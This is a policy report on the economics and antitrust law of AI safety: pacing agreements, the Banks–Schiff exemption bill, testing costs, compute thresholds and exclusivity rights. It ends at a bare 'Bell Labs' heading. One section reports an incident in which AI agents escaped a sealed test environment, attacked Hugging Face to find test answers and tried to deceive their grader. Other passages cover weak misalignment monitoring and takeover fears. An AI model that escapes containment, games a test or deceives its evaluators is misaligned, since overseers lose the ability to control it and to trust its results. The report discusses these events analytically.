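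Two more sources, about digital platforms and the sharing of intellectual property under network effects, are relevant to the structure of the AI market but aren't studies of safety spending. The report cites an article by Nancy Rose for its example of airlines cutting corners. Her earlier study, from 1990, supports a link between low profits and accidents, mainly at smaller carriers, but shows no rise in accident risk after competition increased.

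The report also cites a general economics textbook on risk-taking and the race model by Armstrong and colleagues. The model supports the worry about developers that try to be careful alone, but its result comes from assumptions about a race, not data on firms. The claim that market power makes firms safer is a reasonable hypothesis about AI, but the report presents it as better established than it is. Even if it is correct, a monopoly might not spend enough on safety.

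### How AI developers have behaved

Google's behaviour before and after ChatGPT fits the charter-value argument fairly well. Google had a capable chatbot, LaMDA, and a very profitable search business before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. CNBC reported that in December, Google's head of AI, Jeff Dean, told staff that the company had to move more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers could damage its reputation. By January, according to The New York Times, Google planned to speed up product approvals and reconsider how much risk it would accept.

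Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, in February 2023. An advertisement showed Bard making a mistake about a space telescope, and Google's parent company lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. So Google had a valuable reputation to lose, but it released Bard anyway because it also feared losing its market. Its earlier delay may also have had a commercial motive, since a chatbot could reduce the number of searches that carry advertisements.

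OpenAI's testing periods became shorter as its lead shrank. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that testers had six months to examine GPT-4, but some had less than a week for the company's latest model. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. The Washington Post had reported in 2024 that OpenAI squeezed the main safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. OpenAI denied cutting corners and said automation had made its testing more efficient. Better tools could explain part of the change, and two or three releases from one company are too few to separate their effect from that of competition.

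In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety policy to let it relax some requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first check that doing so would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm, and would announce the change publicly.

Anthropic's decisions show that a developer does not need large profits to hold back a model. Anthropic finished training the first version of Claude in spring 2022, when it had almost no revenue to protect, and used the model for safety research instead of releasing it. It later said that it began offering Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. When it restricted Mythos Preview in 2026, it had far more revenue, but it could still sell access to the organisations it selected, so it gave up less revenue than it would have with a full delay.

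Anthropic weakened another commitment in February 2026, even though it raised $30 billion from investors that month. It dropped a promise not to train a more capable model unless it could show in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that such promises made little sense for one company while competitors were moving ahead quickly. A larger safety budget at Anthropic would not have slowed those competitors.

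Evidence that buyers pay for safety is weaker. Tsoy's model predicts that competing businesses will demand reliable AI, and Anthropic's success with business customers fits this prediction. But these customers may be paying for Claude's programming ability, and sales figures can't show how much of the price is for safety.

Large buyers don't always punish poor safety, either. In July 2025 the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with xAI, less than a week after xAI's chatbot, Grok, praised Hitler. In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. The refusal also won Anthropic some customers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store.

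### Having money and spending it on safety

AI developers' safety grades don't suggest that profits lead naturally to safety work. In summer 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, graded developers' safety practices. It gave Anthropic a C+ and OpenAI a C, though both had lost money in 2024. Google DeepMind received a C− and Meta a D, though Google's parent had made a net profit of about $100 billion that year and Meta about $62 billion, mostly from advertising.

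The two companies that lost money received better grades than the two backed by enormous profits, the opposite of what the profit argument predicts. But of Google and Meta, the more profitable company received the better grade. Four companies are too few for a statistical test, and the grades depend partly on what each company publishes and on a panel's judgement. The grades still show that a parent company can have enormous profits without its AI developer leading on safety. Differences in founders, staff and strategy probably mattered more than profits.

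Competing developers have also accepted some outside scrutiny without market protection. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which examined the risk from misaligned AI agents that the companies use internally.

METR reviewed Anthropic again after Anthropic's finances had improved. In a risk report published in August 2026, Anthropic concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. In a review published in October, METR agreed that this was the best guess, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. It gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

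METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

Anthropic held $131.7 billion at the end of June. Doubling the estimated $360 million it spent on computing for safety over six months would have used about 0.3% of that money. The company had other commitments, including large computing contracts, but a shortage of funds probably does not explain weak monitoring. More spending might improve the monitoring fairly quickly, but reliable methods for detecting misalignment are harder to buy because researchers still have to invent them.

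## Antitrust waivers, pacing agreements and licensing

A developer can fund more safety work on its own, but slowing its competitors takes either a pacing agreement, in which frontier developers jointly limit how fast they raise capabilities, or a government rule that binds them all. An agreement may require an antitrust waiver, which is permission to cooperate in ways that competition law would otherwise forbid. A rule may cost newcomers more than it costs established companies. Developers could therefore gain protection from rivals through measures they support for safety reasons.

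### The Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well AI agents could exploit software flaws, with its usual safeguards off. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide by the law firm Holland & Knight, reports that about 1,200 agents escaped their sealed environment and exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised message board. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that hundreds of them attacked Hugging Face, where they expected to find answers to the test. They also tried to deceive the program grading them.

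In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because of this incident and because AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that the essay never explains how Amodei arrived at this forecast.

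The essay proposes three steps:

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as employees. Anthropic committed to this at once and asked governments to require it of other developers.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

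Amodei wanted the US government to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" for the second step, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. But in that step developers might also agree to limit computing power, the structure of training runs and the use of AI in research, according to Holland & Knight. A waiver that covered only conversations would not protect those limits from antitrust law.

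Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call to slow down, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Altman also promised to let in outside evaluators. But OpenAI did not support the waiver. Its chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already discussed safety for weeks and did not need a waiver. Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks* reports that the three companies were also planning an industry standards body.

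The idea predates the essay. In *Coordinated pausing* (2023), Alaga and Schuett proposed that when one developer's model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, that developer and the others should all pause related work until they had adequate precautions. In one version, the developers all use the same auditor, who can tell them when to stop, so they don't have to negotiate a pace among themselves.

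### Speed limits and perplexity

Amodei published a second essay on 30 November that relied more on legislation. It proposed five rules, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Developers would assess the risks of models they use internally as well as those they sell, undergo mandatory tests and accept embedded evaluators. They would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help build later ones. The government could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities.

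Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait unilaterally. Suppose a developer trains a new model every six months, and each makes research 50% faster than the last. A 90-day wait would then slow its research by about 17%, and a 14-day wait by about 3%. The developer could still sell the new model during the wait. A company with no powerful unreleased model would lose nothing, so this rule would narrow the leaders' advantage instead of protecting it.

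On the same day, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). A developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. Altman and Brockman suggested measuring ability by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

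Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push developers toward more reinforcement learning, which can make a model more capable without improving its predictions of text.

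When the US government controlled air fares, airlines competed on flight frequency and meals. A cap on one measure of AI would similarly shift spending to whatever the cap left out, so developers might save little money and gain little time.

### What a pacing agreement does to profits

An agreement to sell less raises prices. In the earlier Cournot example of a $160 billion market, three developers that jointly cut output to a monopolist's level would each raise their profit before fixed costs from $10 billion to $13.3 billion, at their customers' expense. A joint limit on API access would raise prices and profits in the same way, even if every developer wanted it for safety.

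A limit on training new models, by contrast, lets the developers go on selling the old ones and raises their profit by reducing what they spend to keep up with each other. If each of the three could keep its position by spending $8 billion a year instead of $10 billion, it would gain $2 billion a year without raising its prices. Customers would still have to wait longer for better models.

A pacing agreement could save developers a lot compared with what they now spend on safety. A tenth of Anthropic's research computing in the first half of 2026 was worth at least $590 million, while its computing for safety probably cost about $360 million. This makes a pacing agreement a more plausible way to fund safety work than a right to charge higher prices. But developers that agree only to slow down can spend the savings on anything, including a training run after the agreement ends.

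Each member would also be tempted to cheat, and a secret training run is harder to spot than a price cut. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying pacing commitments. The same evaluators would make a cartel more stable, because each company could trust the others to hold back.

An agreement among American developers wouldn't bind anyone else. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei writes in his second essay that these developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A long slowdown could therefore use up the whole lead. To prevent this, Amodei wants tighter controls on chip exports and stronger measures against distillation. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, which probably requires a deal with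 China. A slowdown that depends on holding back foreign followers protects American developers from competition more than one that includes them.

### The Sherman Act and safety

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company that breaks it can face a fine of $100 million or more, and people who suffer losses can sue for three times the amount. Courts condemn price-fixing and similar agreements without considering any justification, an approach called per se illegality. They judge most other agreements under the rule of reason, weighing how much an agreement harms competition against how much it helps.

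Holland & Knight warns that a court could treat a plain agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output, and so as illegal per se. The firm expects courts to treat developers differently if they invest jointly in safety research but set their own timetables.

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered a professional society's rule that forbade engineers to bid against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to careless work and endanger the public. The Court rejected this defence because Congress had already decided in favour of competition, so the society couldn't defend its rule by arguing that competition itself was harmful.

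Developers that agreed to slow down would make a similar argument about racing. They could try to distinguish their case by arguing that their limit is narrower and aimed at one identified danger, or that safer models would attract more customers and so enlarge the market. The rule of reason allows the second argument because it concerns a benefit to competition. That argument is stronger for reliability than for catastrophic risk, since customers pay for reliability.

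Courts have reasons to distrust safety as a justification. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the largest American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution-control devices. The carmakers had agreed to share the technology without royalties, and the government alleged that this removed each company's reason to install it first. They settled without admitting wrongdoing.

### What developers may already do together

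Sharing safety information carries much less legal risk than limiting output. In 2014, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued a statement on cybersecurity that covered sharing technical information, such as the signature of an attack. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, the agencies considered such sharing unlikely to raise antitrust concerns, unlike exchanges about prices, customers or strategic plans. The statement doesn't settle whether competitors may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases.

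A 2015 law goes further and shields companies from antitrust liability when they share cyber threat information, though disputes have held up its long-term renewal, according to ArcaMax. A developer can therefore tell its competitors how an agent escaped from a test and how to prevent such escapes. It takes a greater antitrust risk if it also says it will postpone its next model and asks them to do the same.

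The National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993 requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the members notify the government in time, anyone who sues successfully can collect only their actual losses instead of three times as much. Several developers could use the Act to fund alignment research jointly, which would reduce underinvestment. But the protection generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, so Holland & Knight describes it as only partial protection for a pacing agreement.

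Companies can also describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department states whether it currently intends to challenge the plan. The letter doesn't stop customers from suing. In 2000 the department approved a plan by an electricity research institute to let energy companies share information about cyberattacks. Stanley Woodward, who heads the department's Antitrust Division, said that any frontier developer with a concern would get a meeting.

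Developers don't need a waiver to lobby together for a law that would slow them all, because the Supreme Court has held since 1961 that antitrust law doesn't punish companies for petitioning the government. Regulating all American frontier developers is the most effective form of pacing, as Amodei's first essay argues, because it would also bind those unwilling to cooperate.

Cooperation short of that still carries some uncertainty. The government withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and hadn't replaced them by July 2026, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*. The uncertainty particularly affects shared tests, since developers that help set a release threshold can influence whether a competitor's model meets it.

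### The Banks–Schiff bill

On 23 July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced an antitrust exemption, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). One clause would let companies exchange information or assistance about certain AI security risks, and a separate clause would let them agree to delay or limit the training, testing, release or use of AI. The risks include weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control over AI, and theft or distillation by China and other specified countries.

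To use the second clause, companies would first have to send the head of the Antitrust Division a written notice describing the risk and the proposed restriction, but they wouldn't need approval. If sued, they would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that at most an insubstantial part of the agreement served another purpose.

The bill has a gap on limits to output. It states that its clause on sharing information doesn't permit price-fixing, market allocation or boycotts, but doesn't state the same for its clause on delays and limits. A summary from the Office of Senator Adam Schiff, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act One Pager* (2026), lists those practices as illegal without distinguishing between the two clauses. The requirement of an exclusive safety purpose would rule out an openly commercial price agreement, but it might still allow a sincere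 limit on the use of a model, which would also raise prices.

An earlier version gave the government more power to object. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, required notice to the FTC as well. It also let either agency seek a court order against companies that were "unreasonably engaging in anticompetitive acts". Under the July bill, once companies have proved a genuine safety purpose, the Attorney General can overcome the exemption only by showing that their agreement would probably increase the security risks overall, even if it would greatly harm customers.

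The bill also sets no time limit on an agreed delay, keeps the notices from the public and doesn't require participants to spend anything on safety. It is still much narrower than a general right to exclude competitors, because it doesn't stop anyone outside the agreement from building or selling a model.

Latta's amendment predates both the Hugging Face incident and Amodei's essay, so neither prompted the idea. Senators tried to add an exemption to the annual defence bill, according to Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026). The separate Senate bill, S. 5105, went to the Judiciary Committee, according to wtfvote.us' *A bill to establish the applicability of antitrust laws to the sharing* (2026), and the House received a companion bill, H.R. 9914, on the same day. Both bills face the same January deadline as the bills on distillation.

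### Critics and supporters of a waiver

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, objected that developers were asking for regulation and an antitrust exemption at the same time, which "sure sounds like moat-digging". Economics supports this concern. Newcomers can undercut companies that agree to sell less, and customers keep some choice when regulation keeps newcomers out but the existing companies still compete. With both an exemption and a barrier to entry, the companies could restrict sales with less fear of competition.

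The request for an exemption also drew criticism from outside the Trump administration. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls it a ruse. Jonathan Kanter, who led the Antitrust Division under President Biden, argued that the law doesn't prohibit legitimate safety collaboration and that companies don't need to coordinate to make safe products. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller Canadian developer Cohere, said that a small group of commercially aligned companies shouldn't write the rules under an antitrust waiver.

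Supporters reply that fear of lawsuits discourages useful cooperation even where a court might allow it. Just Security describes antitrust fears as a central deterrent to developers working together to reduce risk or take enough time to vet new models. A developer that delays alone falls behind, so all of them may release too early even if they would prefer to wait. Google endorsed the Banks–Schiff bill as a source of clear rules for sharing information about threats.

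Recent events partly support both sides, since they show that a developer can slow down alone but its competitors don't have to follow. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment, and did so without a waiver. Google, meanwhile, released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker.

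Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that four consumers have sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies agreed to slow AI. The plaintiffs rely on the companies' public statements. Amodei had written that coordinating the pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman had said that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one.

Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have had to allege facts that suggest an agreement, not just similar behaviour. Public endorsements of the same essay fall somewhere between the two. Google's later releases make a working agreement look less likely, though an agreement can be illegal even if one member ignores it. The lawsuit also helps the supporters' argument in one respect, because it shows that developers can face a costly case merely for discussing a slowdown in public.

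Most of the antitrust experts consulted for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption. Many wanted guidance from the agencies or quick answers to requests for business review letters. One contributor cited the engineers' case to argue that agencies and courts shouldn't weigh safety against competition at all. Another would accept an exemption or guidance for explicit coordination, to keep the rules from gradually eroding.

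Agency guidance would probably be enough for sharing information about incidents and tests, which the law already treats favourably. It would protect a joint pause much less, since an agency's promise not to sue doesn't bind customers or the courts. A developer that wants legal certainty for a pause therefore needs an act of Congress, and Congress could equally require every developer to pause.

### Testing rules and the cost of entry

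President Trump dismissed the call for regulation by asking when industry leaders had ever sought rules that would bankrupt them. But Il Foglio suggests that companies may welcome a rule that costs their rivals more than it costs them, a strategy economists call raising rivals' costs. Anthropic accepted embedded evaluators voluntarily, but they would give it a competitive advantage only if the government imposed them on companies less able to afford them.

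Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the fixed cost of an audit but start-ups can't. For a rough idea of scale, The American Conservative reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year, to act as an evaluator. The table shows what the same bill would mean for companies of other sizes.

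| Annual revenue | $200 million evaluation bill as a share of revenue |
|---|---|
| $68 billion (Anthropic's rate in the third quarter of 2026) | 0.3% |
| $5 billion | 4% |
| $500 million | 40% |
| $50 million | 400% |

A smaller developer would presumably need fewer evaluators, so the table overstates its costs. If costs fell in proportion to revenue, a company with $500 million in revenue would pay about $1.5 million. The true cost is probably between that and the table's figure, because some tests cost the same for every model.

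Most proposals also exempt small companies. Anthropic's framework would cover developers of very large models only if their annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A start-up that builds applications on someone else's model would have no obligations under it. The bipartisan FRONTIER Act in the House would scale audits to a company's revenue and resources.

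For a company that wants to compete at the frontier, evaluation costs little compared with training. Anthropic's $200 million a year for evaluation adds less than 2% to its spending on research computing. The need for chips keeps out far more potential competitors than audits would. The burden of evaluation falls mainly on companies just above the threshold, so a smaller company may avoid growing past it or sell itself to a larger one.

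Delay can hurt a newcomer more than fees do. An established developer can keep selling its previous model while it waits for approval. A newcomer that spends $100 million a month and has nothing else to sell needs another $300 million from investors to survive a three-month wait. A rule that gives evaluators a firm deadline for their decision would therefore be less of a barrier than one that doesn't.

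### Compute thresholds

A threshold based on computing power spares smaller companies, but it also leaves out some capable models. The European Union presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and California's frontier AI law applies above 10^26. By Epoch AI's estimates, Kimi K2.5 is roughly as capable as GPT-5 but would fall below both thresholds, and GPT-5 would fall below California's.

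A fixed threshold also covers less over time. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a model that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.3 × 10^25 in two years. Small companies could then build a model with today's most dangerous abilities without having to test it. Lowering the threshold would bring more of those companies under the rules. The FRONTIER Act would instead base obligations on what a system can do (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This would match obligations to the danger more closely, but someone would still have to test a small developer's model to find out which obligations apply.

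### Licences and discretion

A testing rule protects established developers least when anyone who passes can sell. The US Civil Aeronautics Board, which regulated airlines until the 1980s, went further and asked whether the public needed another carrier. According to Townhall, it approved no new major airline in 40 years. An AI licence that depended on whether the market needed another developer would plainly be market protection.

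Leading developers also can't be sure that officials with the power to block a model will use it only against newcomers. In June 2026 the Trump administration imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw public access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (Lau, Frame and Lennett 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The government lifted the controls at the end of the month.

Anthropic's draft bill would limit that power. The Commerce Department could stop a model only by asking a federal judge, and only if the model posed a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. These limits would protect both newcomers and Anthropic from arbitrary refusals, but they would also make it harder to act on severe risks that are hard to prove in advance.

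Critics also question the evaluators' independence. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said METR had close ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR says it takes no money from AI companies, and its October review sharply criticised Anthropic's evidence on misalignment. Still, an evaluator with inside access to every developer would have great influence over who could compete, so a choice of licensed evaluators would be safer than a single one.

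### Limits on open weights

Rules can exclude open-weight developers even when compliance costs little. The AI Kill Switch Act, which two House members introduced in July, would require companies that develop advanced AI to maintain ways to shut it down, possibly including cutting off users. An API provider can do this by closing accounts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't shut down downloaded copies. If the law applied to those copies, it would effectively ban publishing the weights of advanced models.

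A test before publication is less restrictive, since an open-weight developer can pass it. Safety is a good reason to make that test stricter than the one for API access, because nobody can withdraw the weights later. But open models are the cheapest competitors to closed developers, so closed developers would benefit from the stricter rule and would have an interest in exaggerating the danger.

In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring had kept a plastic alternative out of an influential fire-safety code. They recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against the plastic pipe, which was rejected by 394 votes to 390. The Supreme Court held that the steel pipe makers could face antitrust liability, but accepted that private safety standards can benefit competition if fair procedures prevent interested companies from biasing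 them.

Meta released Muse Spark only through an API, and many of the strongest open-weight models now come from China, so Townhall is out of date in naming Meta as the competitor most exposed to limits on open models. A rule that applied only to American developers would leave the Chinese models available and do little to support closed developers' prices. To protect those prices, the government would also have to stop Americans from using foreign weights. The hosts and start-ups that build on those weights would then lose their cheapest supply, and a company in Hugging Face's position could no longer turn to an open model when commercial APIs blocked its requests.

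## An exclusivity period compared with other ways to pay

An exclusivity period would deliberately protect established developers, which safety rules may already do as a side effect. For a set time, nobody else could sell copies of a developer's model, and the developer would pay for safety work out of the extra profit. Governments already use this kind of bargain to pay for inventions and some medicines, so there is evidence about how well it works and what it costs.

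### The patent bargain

Kenneth Arrow pointed out in 1962 that an invention does the most good if everyone can use it for free, but that an inventor who expects this has little reason to invent it. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) describes the patent as a compromise in which the inventor gets a temporary monopoly and in return publishes the invention. Arrow thought that the best results required a government, or some other body that didn't need to make a profit, to pay for research.

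William Nordhaus worked out what the compromise costs in *Invention, Growth, and Welfare* (1969). Suppose an invention makes a product $1 cheaper to produce. While the patent lasts, the inventor keeps the price unchanged, sells 100 million units a year and earns $100 million. When the patent expires, the price falls by $1 and buyers use 120 million units a year. During the patent, buyers miss out on 20 million units a year, each worth on average 50 cents more to them than it costs to make. That is a loss of $10 million a year, or 10 cents for each dollar the inventor earns.

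A longer patent encourages more invention but prolongs this loss, and each added year encourages less invention than the one before. At 10% interest, a 20-year right to a steady income is worth about 85% of a permanent one, and a 30-year right is worth about 94%.

### The case for exclusivity

Exclusivity has some advantages over public money. Congress doesn't have to appropriate money every year, and a developer whose model nobody wants earns nothing from its exclusivity. Exclusivity can also make up for time spent on testing. Levin and colleagues note that a 1984 law extended American drug patents because safety regulation had delayed the sale of new drugs. Similarly, a frontier developer that held a model back for three months could get three months of protection after releasing it.

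Goldstein and Salib think that a bit of market power rewards innovation, but that today's level of concentration in AI may already be close to ideal. Their view is therefore an argument against breaking up existing market power, but it doesn't support creating more through an exclusivity period.

Their reasoning depends on a "sweet spot" where firms face enough competition to keep improving but can still profit from doing so. They attribute the idea to Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, and cite an early version of a growth model that the two published in 1992. That model has no sweet spot. Outsiders make all the innovations, and more competition always means less innovation because it reduces the profits they can expect.

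*Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) argues that innovation first rises and then falls as competition increases. In its model, firms already in the market can innovate too. Fierce competition makes two firms with equally good technology innovate more, because getting ahead is their only way to make a decent profit. It makes a firm that has fallen behind innovate less, because catching up would only bring it into a price war. Aghion and colleagues found this rise and fall among 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994, with innovation peaking where profits, after the cost of capital, were about 5% of sales.

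A defender of exclusivity could argue that AI is already past the peak. Anthropic's operating profit was between 8% and 9% of revenue in the second quarter of 2026, but in the third quarter it made a loss of about 3%, before the cost of capital. This is weak evidence, because a fast-growing company's losses depend on how much it spends on future models as well as on how hard its rivals compete. In the 2005 model, the peak also comes at a higher level of competition in industries where followers can copy more easily. The model therefore treats easy copying, the usual reason for wanting to protect AI developers, as a reason to want more competition.

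Later studies disagree about the curve. *Product Market Competition, Creative Destruction and Innovation* (Griffith and Van Reenen, 2021) reports that researchers found the same shape in France and Switzerland, a negative relationship between competition and innovation in American data, and a positive one in Spain. It finds that competition helps innovation more often than it hurts. One reason, which Arrow pointed out, is that a monopolist's new product replaces profits it already earns. If it earns $10 billion from its current model and could earn $15 billion from a better one, it gains $5 billion by developing the better one, while a newcomer would gain the full $15 billion.

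The curve also describes innovation rather than safety work. Aghion and colleagues measured innovation by counting patents and their citations in later patents. A market structure that maximised innovation in AI might produce more capable models sooner, with no more safety work than before.

### What companies rely on instead of patents

Most industries pay for research without much help from patents. Levin and colleagues asked 650 research executives in 130 lines of business to rate ways of protecting the profits from an innovation on a scale of 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). The table gives the average scores.

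| Method | New processes | New products |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 3.5 | 4.3 |
| Patents, to earn royalties | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Secrecy | 4.3 | 3.6 |
| Lead time | 5.1 | 5.4 |
| Learning by producing | 5.0 | 5.1 |
| Sales and service | 4.6 | 5.6 |

Drugs were the main exception, with a score of 6.5 for product patents, compared with 3.4 from computer makers. Levin and colleagues suggest this is because a chemist can easily show whether two molecules are identical, whereas engineers may argue for years about whether two complicated machines work in the same way. AI models are more like the machines, since two models can do the same job with completely different weights.

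Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, got similar answers from 1,478 research laboratories in 1994. Most industries relied chiefly on secrecy and lead time, and least on patents. Many companies took out patents anyway, to block their rivals' patents or to use in negotiations. Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2023), in *Innovation and Appropriability*, used census data for 2008 to 2015 and found that companies still considered trade secrets more important than patents, with the life sciences again an exception. But they also found that companies with patents did more than 90% of American research and development, so patents may matter more to the biggest spenders than to the average company.

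These surveys cover patents as they exist, and a new right that was easier to enforce could be worth more. But frontier developers already have the two protections that most industries prefer, since they keep their weights secret and usually have a lead of some months. Stronger rights could also slow progress where each invention builds on the last. Levin and colleagues doubt that semiconductors would have advanced as quickly in the 1950s and 1960s if companies had been able to stop one another from using new ideas.

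### A safety exclusivity

The most plausible model for an AI scheme is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983. When the Food and Drug Administration approves a company's drug for a rare disease, usually one that affects fewer than 200,000 people in the United States, it won't approve the same drug from anyone else for that disease for seven years. Competitors can still sell a different drug, or the same one if they show that their version is safer or more effective. Companies brought fewer than ten such drugs to market in the decade before the Act and have brought hundreds since. The Act also created grants and a tax credit, so exclusivity isn't the only cause of the increase.

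An AI version might protect developers that spent a required amount on safety work, as checked by an outside auditor. For 12 months after such a developer released a model, nobody else could sell a model distilled from it in the United States. Rivals could still train similar models independently. They could also sell a distilled model if evaluators found it safer than the original, which would give them a reason to improve its safety.

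Nobody appears to have publicly proposed an exclusivity period to fund safety work. Tiwari's statute against large-scale extraction would restrict copying, but it wouldn't require any safety work. Existing proposals for tax credits would reward safety work without restricting rivals.

The right covers only distilled models because a broader one would be dangerous. If it covered every model with the same abilities, the first developer to release one could shut out others that had developed those abilities independently, and the race to be first would intensify. But the narrow right is worth less, and a regulator would have to prove distillation. The dispute over Kimi K3 showed that this is difficult.

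**Counting safety spending.** A company that could earn billions by meeting a safety spending target would try to count as much of its spending as possible. If 6% of its research computing went to safety alone and another 10% made models both safer and more useful, it could raise its reported share from 6% to 16% by counting both, without doing anything new. China has tried a similar test, cutting taxes for companies whose research spending exceeded a set share of sales. Zhao Chen and colleagues estimated in 2021 that relabelled expenses made up about 24% of the research spending these companies reported.

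Another American drug rule avoids much of this problem. The FDA can ask a company to test a drug in children, and a company that does the requested studies gets six more months of exclusivity. An AI regulator could similarly ask for particular tests or research and ignore how much they cost. The regulator would have to know what to ask for, which is easier for tests than for unsolved problems in alignment.

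A seven-year exclusivity period would be far too long for a model. If a model's earnings halve every eight months, roughly in line with Epoch AI's estimate of how quickly models become cheaper to reproduce, seven years would cover 99.9% of its lifetime earnings. Two years would cover 88%, one year 65% and six months 41%. The right would therefore have to last months, and a regulator that took six months to check the safety spending would use up much of that period.

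An American exclusivity right could stop American cloud companies from hosting a distilled model, but it couldn't stop a company in China from selling one to customers in India or Brazil. Those customers would pay less than American companies for much the same abilities. The developer's extra profit would come only from the American market, so it would be smaller than the full value of its lead.

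A regulator could order American hosts to remove a distilled open-weight model, but it would struggle to find companies that had downloaded the model and were running it themselves. Exclusivity also offers nothing to a developer that publishes its weights, however much it spends on safety. The scheme would therefore reward only closed developers and give others a reason to stop publishing.

### Exclusive rights over safety methods

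Exclusivity could instead cover the safety research itself, so that a developer with a better way to detect deception could charge other developers for using it. Suppose five rivals would pay $50 million, $40 million, $20 million, $10 million and $5 million for the method. If the owner must set one price, it earns the most by charging $40 million, which brings in $80 million from two customers. The other three rivals go without, although letting them use the method would cost almost nothing. These three value the method least, and their models may pose the greatest risk to the public.

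The history of the transistor suggests that access matters more than the exact price. AT&T began licensing its transistor patents in 1952 and ran symposia to teach other companies how to use the technology. Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, in *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies*, found that use of the transistor then spread dramatically, and that a later cut in royalties made no further difference. A modest fee for a safety method might therefore do little harm if the owner had to license it to everyone and explain how it worked, but the fee wouldn't pay for much research.

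### Bell Labs

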